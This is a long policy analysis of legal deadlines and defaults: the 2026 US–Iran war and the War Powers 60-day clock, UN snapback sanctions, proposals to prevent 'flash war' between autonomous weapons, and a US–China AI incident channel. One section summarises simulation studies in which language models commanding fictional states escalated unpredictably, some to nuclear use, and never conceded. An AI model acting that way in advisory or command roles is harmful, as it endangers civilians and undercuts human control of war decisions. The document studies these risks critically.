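The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. President Donald Trump reported this to Congress on 2 March, but Manes (2026) points out in *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress* that he didn't explain why he hadn't asked for authorisation first. The 60-day deadline was therefore 1 May. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, had said he would not support the war beyond that date without a vote. CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices* quotes him as saying that 60 days are enough for a president to take emergency measures "and then remit a decision to the duly elected representatives of the people".

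A ceasefire began on 7 April, 38 days into the war. Six days later the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports, and on 19 April American forces disabled an Iranian-flagged ship by firing at its engine. On 30 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". The next day, Trump (2026) told Congress in a letter that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated".

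If the ceasefire had paused the clock, as Hegseth claimed, Trump would have had 24 days left when fighting resumed, but if the war had ended, as Trump claimed, he would get a full 60 days for the next round of fighting.

The argument is plausible in some cases. A president whose war really ends on day 38 has complied with the law, and a separate clash years later should start a new clock. Anderson notes that several earlier administrations, of both parties, had argued that each round of intermittent hostilities started its own clock, as Joe Biden's did for air strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. But those presidents could describe each strike as a separate event with no clear expectation of another. In 2026 Trump was repeatedly threatening to resume bombing, and the law covers imminent hostilities as well as actual ones.

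Democratic senators made a similar case in a letter of 7 June (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). They cited a 1973 congressional report, according to which "hostilities" included a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear danger of armed conflict. A naval blockade surely fits that description. The State Department's legal adviser had also written in April that the end of an armed conflict depends on what both sides intend and do, so a ceasefire or peace talks alone would not end one.

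The administration was not consistent about when wars end, either. *The War Clock Never Stopped*, a commentary by POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the war, points out that the legal adviser also described the conflict with Iran as "ongoing" since at least June 2025. On that view, the war continued through the long lull before February 2026 but stopped during a few weeks of ceasefire in the spring.

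Trump's letter also weakened a Republican effort to hold a vote on authorising the war. Under the 1973 law, a bill to authorise a war is guaranteed a fast route to a vote only if a member introduces it at least 30 days before the deadline. That cutoff falls halfway through the 60 days, when most members still feel little pressure to decide. Senate leaders refused to fast-track a proposal by Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, that would have set conditions on the war.

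Congress voted more than 20 times on measures to stop the war. These were some of the Senate's votes:

| Date in 2026 | Measure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Joint resolution | 47 | 50 |
| 19 May | Motion to take a joint resolution out of committee | 50 | 47 |
| 23 June | Concurrent resolution, passed by the House in early June | 50 | 48 |
| 24 September | Concurrent resolution, passed by the House in July | 49 | 50 |
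| 19 November | Concurrent resolution, passed by the House in September | 48 | 51 |

With the vote of 23 June, both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces from hostilities for the first time since 1973, according to Zengerle (2026). The absence of two Republican opponents helped the resolution pass. Earlier that day, the White House had dismissed the resolution in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy H. Con. Res. 86* (2026). It cited *Chadha* to argue that concurrent resolutions "lack the force of law", and added that there were no current hostilities to withdraw from.

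In a notice dated 10 July, Trump told Congress that hostilities with Iran had resumed on 7 July, and the administration started a new 60-day count. *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that he blamed Iranian attacks on commercial ships, which he said broke a memorandum he had signed with Iran on 17 June. POGO replies that the two countries had kept striking each other through May and the first half of June, and that the memorandum brought just over a week without strikes.

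The second clock ran out around 8 September, again without an authorisation, and the fighting continued. In early November American forces struck Iran's Qeshm Island, and Washington called the strikes defensive, according to *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump’s authority to launch further Iran strikes* (Weiss, 2026). Earlier administrations had argued that returning fire in self-defence during an otherwise lawful mission doesn't start a clock.

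Anderson thinks the deadline still constrains presidents a little. They change their operations and legal arguments so they appear to comply, partly to avoid giving a court a clear violation to rule on. He also expected the deadline to give Republicans a neutral reason to break with Trump as the war went on. Susan Collins of Maine did so on 30 April, citing the end of the 60 days, and others followed in May and June.

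By autumn this effect had faded in the Senate. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted for the September resolution and against the November one. He told CBS News (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*) that it was "just a statement from Congress" and that he had already made that statement. Legislators have less reason to take a political risk for a vote that can't stop a war.

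Voters answered more clearly in the elections of 3 November, when Republicans lost control of both chambers. Vice President JD Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war." The elections held the party accountable, but they came eight months after the first strikes, and the new Congress would not sit until January 2027.

### How snapback gets round a veto

The Security Council passed Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015 to endorse a deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The Western governments worried that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any new sanctions. Even without a veto, new sanctions would need nine of the Council's 15 votes.

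The negotiators solved this by changing the question. Instead of asking the Council to impose sanctions, they had it vote on whether to *keep them lifted*. This is *snapback*, the return of lifted sanctions by default unless a new decision keeps them lifted:

- **Before the notification.** Under the deal, a party with a complaint first takes it to a joint commission for 15 days. Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both then have 15 days, and the commission has five more to consider the board's opinion.
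- **Day 0.** A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
- **Day 10.** If no member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president must propose one.
- **Day 30.** The Council must have voted by this day.
- **Midnight GMT after day 30.** Unless the Council has adopted the resolution, the provisions of six earlier resolutions apply again.

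France alone can bring back the sanctions on Iran by vetoing the resolution that would continue sanctions relief, even if the other 14 Security Council members support it. Russia can't use its veto to stop the sanctions, because vetoing that resolution would also bring them back.

Snapback is legally automatic but slow. A government must first decide to complain, and the steps above take about 65 days in full. Even after the deadline, ministries must change their own rules before banks and shipping companies have to act differently. A trading halt takes effect within a second of its trigger, while snapback leaves a month for diplomacy, with sanctions set to return if it fails.

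The power to trigger snapback would also expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025 if nobody used it first. After that, the old sanctions could return only through a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

### The attempt of 2020

Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018. On 14 August 2020 his administration asked the UN Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire in October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered a notification to start snapback.

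He argued that Resolution 2231 listed the United States by name as a participant, and that nothing in the text removed it. Thirteen of the other 14 members replied that a country that had announced its withdrawal was no longer a participant, so the notification had no effect. The wording gave the American reading some support, but the other reading fit the resolution's purpose better, since it would be odd for a government to leave a deal and keep the right to punish others for breaking it.

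Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency, declined to act on the notification because the members didn't agree. No one put a draft resolution to the vote. On 19 September the United States declared that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government disregarded the declaration. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wrote that he could not proceed while the matter was uncertain. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the American claim.

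### Thirty days in 2025

Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60%, far above the agreed limit of 3.67%, and it restricted international inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 August the three governments notified the Council, early enough for the process to end before their power expired and before Russia took over the Council presidency in October.

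The European governments offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its stock of highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the UN's nuclear agency agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but the governments didn't think this was enough.

South Korea, as Council president, put the required draft to a vote on 19 September. Four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. The draft fell five votes short, so no veto was needed. On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months to allow more talks, but their proposal failed by the same margin, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions. At midnight GMT on the night of 27–28 September the sanctions returned, including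 an arms embargo and bans on uranium enrichment and on work on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The EU and Britain restored their own measures within days.

Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the three European governments had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and had failed to deliver the economic relief promised to Iran. The Europeans answered that they had begun the procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had moved further beyond the deal's limits since then. On 18 October Iran, Russia and China told the UN in a letter that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. Governments now disagree about which sanctions are law. Because Russia and China are the countries most likely to supply Iran with weapons, their refusal weakens the arms embargo considerably.

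The default worked as intended in the Council, where neither Russia nor China could block it. But it couldn't make them enforce sanctions they considered invalid, and it didn't settle the nuclear dispute. Iran declared that the Cairo agreement no longer applied, and the Europeans had already carried out their strongest threat. The bombing of February 2026 began five months later.

### When a deadline produces a decision

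A deadline puts pressure on whoever loses something when it passes. The European governments would have lost the power of snapback in October 2025, so they decided in August. Iran stood to lose its sanctions relief, and it signed an inspection agreement within two weeks. Neither side conceded enough for a settlement, but both had to state their terms. The War Powers Resolution deadline should put similar pressure on the president, but he loses little if he can continue the military action after it passes. Members of Congress may even prefer to let the deadline pass, because they avoid a vote that could embarrass them later.

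It also matters who carries out the default. British, French and EU officials wanted the sanctions back and could restore their own without anyone's consent, whereas the 60-day limit depends on the president to obey it. Congress could write a default that it controls. In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed cutting the limit to 20 days and automatically ending an operation's funding if Congress hadn't approved it. A funding cut-off might endanger troops who are still in combat, so such a law would need to keep paying for their defence and withdrawal. A president would probably also veto it.

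Existing budget deadlines give Congress some of this power, because a president can't spend new money until Congress votes for it. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* that Senate Democrats were considering using the talks on government funding, which had a deadline of 11 December. But Kosovo shows that if Congress funds a war without explicitly refusing to authorise it, government lawyers may later treat the funding as consent. Anderson therefore advises putting that refusal into every defence spending law.

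Disputes over validity have mostly come from vague triggers. The deadlines were exact to the day, but whether they had been triggered depended on words such as "hostilities" and "participant", which interested governments defined for themselves. No court has ruled on whether the 2026 ceasefire stopped the deadline from running, and no court had to rule on the snapback of 2020 or 2025. The Lebanon law avoided such a dispute because Congress and the president agreed on a starting date and wrote it into the text.

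Better drafting could remove some of the ambiguity. Congress could define a blockade as hostilities and count all fighting with the same country within a year towards a single 60-day limit. Trump's first clock would then have resumed in July 2026 with at most 24 days left. The drafters of Resolution 2231 could have stated that a government loses the right of snapback when it leaves the deal, which would have prevented the 2020 dispute. That would not have helped in 2025, because Russia and China objected to the outcome as well as the procedure.

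Expiry dates can also end something that ought to continue. A short limit may encourage an enemy to hold out until it passes, and a president may escalate early to get results in time. Leaving out the date has proved worse in at least one case. Congress set no expiry date when it authorised force in September 2001, and presidents were still citing that authorisation two decades later.

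## Proposals to stop escalation between autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a further human order, could start a war in seconds, while the War Powers Resolution gives Congress 60 days to decide whether to authorize a war that has already begun. People who study these weapons worry about a *flash war*, in which two sides' automated systems escalate against each other before anyone can intervene. No known war has started this way, so the proposals for preventing one draw on analogies, wargames and simulations, and most still lack detail.

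### How a flash war could start

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned of flash war in his 2018 *Foreign Policy* article "A Million Mistakes a Second." He pointed out that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that stock exchanges have.

Suppose two countries claim the same uninhabited island, and each patrols it with armed drone boats. The rules below are invented, but each would look sensible to the navy that wrote it:

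1. Country A's boat swerves to avoid a fishing vessel and comes within 500 metres of country B's boat.
2. B's boat jams the radio of any armed vessel that comes so close.
3. A's boat treats jamming as the start of an attack and points its gun at the source.
4. B's boat detects the gun's movement and fires.
5. A's missile battery on shore, which defends A's vessels automatically, sinks B's boat and the crewed ship that launched it.

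Sailors have now died, and neither government has decided anything. Each navy could have tested its own boat thoroughly without finding this sequence, because the fault lies in how the two boats interact. Neither navy will share its software with the other, and both keep updating it. Even an engineer with both programs couldn't test every sequence. If each boat makes five moves, with 20 options for each move, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences.

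CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Scharre, explains why software may handle such an encounter worse than a sailor. A captain can understand an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can disregard an order that no longer makes sense. A program follows its rules even in situations its commanders never imagined. The other government can't tell whether a shot came from an order, a rule or a malfunction. One reason to make a boat autonomous is so that it can operate without radio contact, but if it loses contact, its own government can't recall it after agreeing to a ceasefire.

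Militaries may accept these dangers because they fear being slower than an enemy. Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Chinese writers call the point at which combat outruns human control a "battlefield singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

### Flight time and decision time

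Faster decisions may gain an army very little, though, because most weapons still take a while to arrive. The table compares a human who needs ten minutes to decide with a machine that needs one second, using rounded speeds:

| Attack | Time to arrive | Total with a human decision | Total with a machine decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile, 1,000 km at 900 km/h | 67 min | 77 min | 67 min |
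| Small drone, 2 km at 100 km/h | 72 sec | 11 min 12 sec | 1 min 13 sec |
| Malicious command to a computer | Under 1 sec | About 10 min | Under 2 sec |

The machine makes the missile attack only 13% faster, and a fleet that needs two days to reach the fighting gains almost nothing from a one-second decision. This is a good reason to doubt that every part of a war will speed up, or that a military must automate everything to keep pace.

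The argument fails for short-range drones and cyber attacks, where humans account for almost all of the delay. But cyber attackers often spend weeks or months getting into a network, so speed matters mainly once they are inside or when a defender's system selects a response.

Flight time delays the damage from long-range missiles more than it delays the decisions to launch them. If each side's system launches missiles as soon as it detects a launch, dozens could be in the air before the first one lands. A safeguard against escalation with long-range weapons therefore has to work before launch, unless the sender can call off the attack on the way, as the US Strategic Air Command could with its bombers.

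### No exchange can halt both armies

Trading halts depend on an authority that can stop all traders at once. Opposing militaries have no such authority over them, just as in 1914, and a military that pauses alone gives its enemy time to sink its ships or take ground.

Armies hide their numbers and movements, so escalation is harder to measure than a fall in the stock market, which exchanges track with a public index. A pause in a battle may also bring in reinforcements, whereas a trading halt tends to bring in buyers.

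Without a common authority, a rule lasts only if each side does better by keeping it. Horowitz and Scharre have in mind a rule like driving on the right, where a driver who breaks it crashes too. *Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares escalation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, though both would do better if neither attacked. The prisoner's dilemma fits a battle in which the first shot wins, but driving is the better comparison for two patrol drones that neither navy wants to lose.

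### Rules for encounters between drones

Horowitz and Scharre propose an *international autonomous incidents agreement*, modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous aircraft, ships and vehicles behave near another country's forces. Militaries could also notify each other before sending such systems into disputed areas, consult about problems, and keep a hotline for incidents.

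One possible rule is a "shoot-second posture", under which a drone fires only if someone has fired at it. A country could announce this rule for its own drones without waiting for a treaty. The rule is probably easier to accept for drones than for crewed ships, because waiting for the first shot endangers a machine rather than sailors' lives. But the drone has to detect correctly that someone has fired at it. If two opposing drones misclassify the same explosion, each will register it as a shot from the other.

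Commanders could stop a drone only while they had contact with it. A hotline would be too slow to stop the first exchange of shots, but it could keep other ships from joining the fight.

The agreement's main advantage is that a rival can check compliance without seeing any code, because the crew of a passing ship can see whether a drone keeps its distance and holds its fire. A year of compliance is decent evidence of how the drone will behave on peacetime patrols, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave after a software update or in a wartime mode that it has never used in public.

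Horowitz and Scharre also discuss maritime prize law, which European states developed from the 12th century onwards. Warships and privateers spent long periods beyond the reach of orders, so the law set out which ships captains could attack, how they had to identify themselves and how they had to treat crews. These rules broke down in the First World War because submarines had to surface to obey them, which exposed them to attack. A shoot-second rule could fail in the same way if a new weapon made the first shot decisive.

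The United States and China signed agreements on encounters between their forces in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents continued. Still, in 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, recommended confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop game that CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran with expert players. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. Adopting such rules alone can make sense because a drone that avoids collisions protects its owner from an unwanted crisis whatever the other side does. This argument is weaker for rules that require holding fire against an opponent who often shoots.

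CNAS describes two further measures. Militaries could mark drones with paint, lights or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. However, a government might use false markings, and even trained operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems would do. Governments could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route. This is most needed in disputed waters, but a government that withdraws its drones from them may seem to be giving up its claim.

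### Tripwires inside one command system

An *escalation tripwire* is a rule in a command system that blocks an escalatory move until a human approves it. Arms control experts proposed these tripwires to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, at an informal meeting on 24 November 2020. According to Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, they feared that commanders on both sides would rely on AI until the battle moved too fast for anyone to understand, which could lead to early, unintended use of nuclear weapons.

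A tripwire responds to the action the system is about to take. It might let an air-defence system shoot down an incoming drone but hold back a strike on the airfield the drone came from. If nobody approves the strike, it doesn't happen, which is also the default in positive control.

This design needs no treaty, and one side can break a loop by stopping its own responses. In the island example, a tripwire on A's shore battery would have saved the crewed ship even if B had no safeguards. If the attack is real, though, the side with the tripwire loses time.

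A rival can't see a tripwire and may plan as if it didn't exist. Publishing the details would help, but it would also show an attacker which strikes will meet a delayed response. The experts' proposal, as Klare reports it, doesn't define an escalatory move or settle what happens when no authorised person can be reached. An officer with ten seconds to decide may also approve whatever the system recommends, which is why the essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that human involvement may only delay escalation. That is probably right for a swarm of drones two kilometres away, but it seems too pessimistic about a missile strike on another country's territory, where taking a few minutes to think would do little harm.

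Klare writes that the Commission included all of the experts' recommendations "in one form or another". The summary in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* is narrower. It recommends that the government affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, seek the same promise from Russia and China, and discuss with both countries how AI affects crises. None of its five recommendations requires a tripwire for conventional weapons. The Commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, and it thought these weapons could bring military and even humanitarian benefits.

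### A circuit breaker written into a treaty

The Pennsylvania essay proposes a mechanism closer to a trading halt. Its authors are Kyle Brown, a US Army battalion commander, Julian Gould, a mathematician, and Jesse Hamilton, who has worked as an artilleryman and a bond trader. They would measure a conflict with an "escalation metric" that combines the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons. If the metric rose too fast, a circuit breaker in every autonomous weapon and AI decision system, on all sides, would pause or reduce offensive action. Surveillance would stay on so that commanders could see what was happening.

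Because no one controls a battlefield centrally, the proposal calls for a treaty that would require each state to build the same breaker into its own systems. It cites the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban as a precedent for such cooperation.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton also see that an aggressor might benefit from the breaker. Suppose it trips when more than 200 vehicles join the fighting within an hour. An attacker lands 150 on an island and stops. The defender sends 100 to drive them off, which brings the total to 250, and both sides pause while the attacker still holds the island. Brown, Gould and Hamilton reply that the metric should also count subtler kinds of aggression, and that defenders could still respond proportionally. They accept some short-term defeats in order to avoid a larger war. A small state that expects an invasion is unlikely to accept such defeats, and if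 defenders may keep shooting, both sides will claim self-defense.

The essay also leaves out most of the mechanism, including the threshold, the length of the pause, the rule for ending it and who would calculate the metric. Without an agreed count, each side would rely on its own estimate, so one side's breaker could trip while the other's didn't. An enemy might also use decoys to trip a breaker.

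Checking compliance would be harder than with chemical weapons. Inspectors can count drums of chemicals, but after they leave, a programmer can remove a breaker in minutes. NSCAI judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with arms control of AI-enabled weapons, and asked the government to work on the problem. Five years later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that there is still no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

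A more limited circuit breaker might work in a single disputed area. For example, two countries could agree that after any shot, all their drones will withdraw ten kilometres for an hour. Each could watch the other's drones leave, and neither would lose much if the other cheated. This would not stop a planned invasion, but it could help keep an accidental clash between two patrols from escalating.

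### Automated self-defence and the decision to go to war

Most rules for military AI concern how an army fights once a war has begun. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) examines how AI could affect whether a war begins. AI could do this by advising leaders or through *automated self-defence*, in which a system responds to what it classifies as an attack and so starts an armed conflict. The paper's examples of automated self-defence are encounters between underwater or aerial drones and automatic responses to cyber attacks.

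The UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence against an armed attack. Normally a government decides whether one has occurred, but with an autonomous weapon, a program makes that judgment in seconds. A US president could also describe the weapon's response as returning fire and deny that it had started the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities without congressional approval.

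Erskine and Miller find that governments have hardly discussed this. The UN's expert group deals with lethal autonomous weapons. A political declaration that 51 countries signed in 2023 refers to humanitarian law, which governs conduct during a war. A document that 61 states supported, from a 2024 summit in Seoul, mentions escalation, a lower threshold for conflict and the UN Charter, but it isn't binding. Governments are reluctant to accept limits on how they decide to go to war, and they do most of that work in secret. Erskine and Miller admit that their forecast is partly speculative, which makes the problem easier to put off.

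These proposals identify the gap between fast automated responses and slow human decisions, but they don't design a way to stop escalation. An automated system responds to whatever its programmers defined as an attack, and a rival may learn that definition only when the system responds. Eisenhower's secret instructions were more careful because they set different rules for different targets. A government could likewise let a program block a cyber attack at once but require a minister's approval before the program attacks the computers from which the intrusion came. Intruders often work through other people's computers, so an automatic counterattack could shut down a hospital in a neutral country.

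### Wargames and the first language-model simulations

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes an exploratory wargame in which human players commanded autonomous forces. The speed of those forces led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is worrying because it gives a leader who wants to look determined a reason to remove human control during a crisis.

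Later studies put language models in command. In each simulation in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one model played eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The prompts didn't say that the events were simulated. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warned against treating the results as strong evidence of how such systems would generally act, because details of the prompts probably affected the results.

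*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with details of the scenario. The human comparison makes this study especially useful because experts escalate in wargames too.

### Can a prompt reduce escalation?

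Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful opening scenario from Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Then they tried lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and adding a few dozen words to the prompt. They ran each version ten times:

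| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| With a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| With an instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| With an instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also reduced the number of nuclear attacks across the ten runs from about six to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

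The changes are easy and clearly worth making, but they don't justify that conclusion. Countries still escalated even under the best prompt, with a score of 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 under the original. Ten runs are too few to show that a rare disaster has become rare enough. The score also doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave up everything would do very well. And a rival can't see the prompt, and an officer could change it in a minute.

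### Newer models in nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. They played 21 games, 329 turns in all. On each turn both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ, before learning the other's choice. These are the shares of each model's games in which it reached three levels of escalation:

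| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one, to represent a malfunction or a disobeyed order, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had already chosen very high levels of escalation, while Gemini's was deliberate. These accidents are the part of the simulation closest to a flash war, in which an opponent sees a drone's shot but not the reason for it.

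GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Even so, the result suggests that a circuit breaker with a known end could prompt an attack just before or after the pause.

None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when they were losing. They sometimes reduced the violence, but if a mechanism stopped the shooting, someone else would still have to negotiate.

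*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) got much less escalatory answers by asking models single questions. It gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions, five times each, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Recommendations to threaten or use them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. That rate averaged 31% across the models when North Korea was the country asking for advice and 10% when it was the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

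Models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often. This is another reason not to rely on a low temperature, which makes a model's answers more predictable but not necessarily safer.

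The difference in format probably explains much of the gap between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues. Payne's models faced an opponent for many turns and could win or lose, whereas Jensen's gave one piece of advice and never saw a reply. Most of the models were also different. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two AI-led nuclear powers and answered the title question with "We Don't Know".

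### What simulations cannot show

None of these language-model studies simulates a flash war between weapons. A turn usually stands for a day or a round of decisions, and the players are general-purpose language models. A drone boat's control program has different inputs, far fewer options and much less time to act. The studies are better evidence about the advice a commander might get from an AI assistant. That advice could also start a war, though more slowly than autonomous weapons could.

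The simulations also leave out most of the people who might stop escalation, including allies, lawyers and legislators. Neither the models nor the human players suffer if a city is destroyed, so even a comparison with experts can't show how a frightened president would behave. The models may also have learned from fiction and strategy games to treat a crisis as a contest to win. Each result applies only to the model versions and prompts tested.

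The most informative test would run two countries' actual control programs against each other. Rivals are unlikely to allow this, but allies could start with their own drone boats in joint exercises, where a bad interaction would mean the loss of a boat. They would learn which rules for keeping distance and holding fire work when different teams wrote the programs, and could publish those rules for other countries to copy.

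## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a communication channel for telling each other when an AI system causes trouble. They are still unlikely to test their drones' control programs against each other. Each government's text describes the channel in one sentence, and most of what the channel needs to work is still missing.

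### The texts of September 2026

The dialogue dates to May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that they agreed to start government talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

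US and Chinese trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before and during Xi's return visit. US officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, which Bessent described to reporters as "moving from opaque to more transparency", according to War on the Rocks. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, says that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up the AI dialogue within their trade talks and held its first session that week.

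The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) came out late on 25 September, Washington time, and the Chinese text followed on the 26th. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In each text, the governments promise a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session by or in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

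The American and Chinese texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use this term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and the ministry's own text says "AI". The difference does no harm while both governments treat the terms as synonyms. But a government that didn't want to report an accident could argue that an ordinary model isn't superintelligent. The disputes over Iran sanctions and the 60-day war limit also depended on single words.

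Putting the dialogue inside the trade talks is practical because Bessent and He meet often and can reach their presidents, but a quarrel over trade could interrupt the AI talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met three days later and discussed AI, which is encouraging, though the dispute was a fairly mild test.

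Military accidents have separate channels. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. A working group of defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Defence officials would presumably handle a collision between drones, but it is less clear who would handle a commercial AI system that got into a military network.

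### Human control of military decisions

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He warned that the two sides should have no illusions about their differences. China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list these subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes, so they may be only what Washington hopes to discuss.

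Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These two rules cover different things. A ship's air-defence system that fires by itself at an incoming missile breaks the first rule, unless switching it on counts as human involvement, but it arguably complies with the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves each target, one who watches and can stop the system, or a commander who wrote its rules a year earlier. Engineers would need a much more exact definition to build an escalation tripwire.

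VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which carries the Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent said but far more general. Bessent was in Shenzhen and may well have reported the conversation accurately, but a spoken understanding that only one side has described gives neither army much reason to change its plans.

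The 2024 statement has a firmer basis. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers a single decision that both governments already wanted to keep in human hands, so neither had to give up much.

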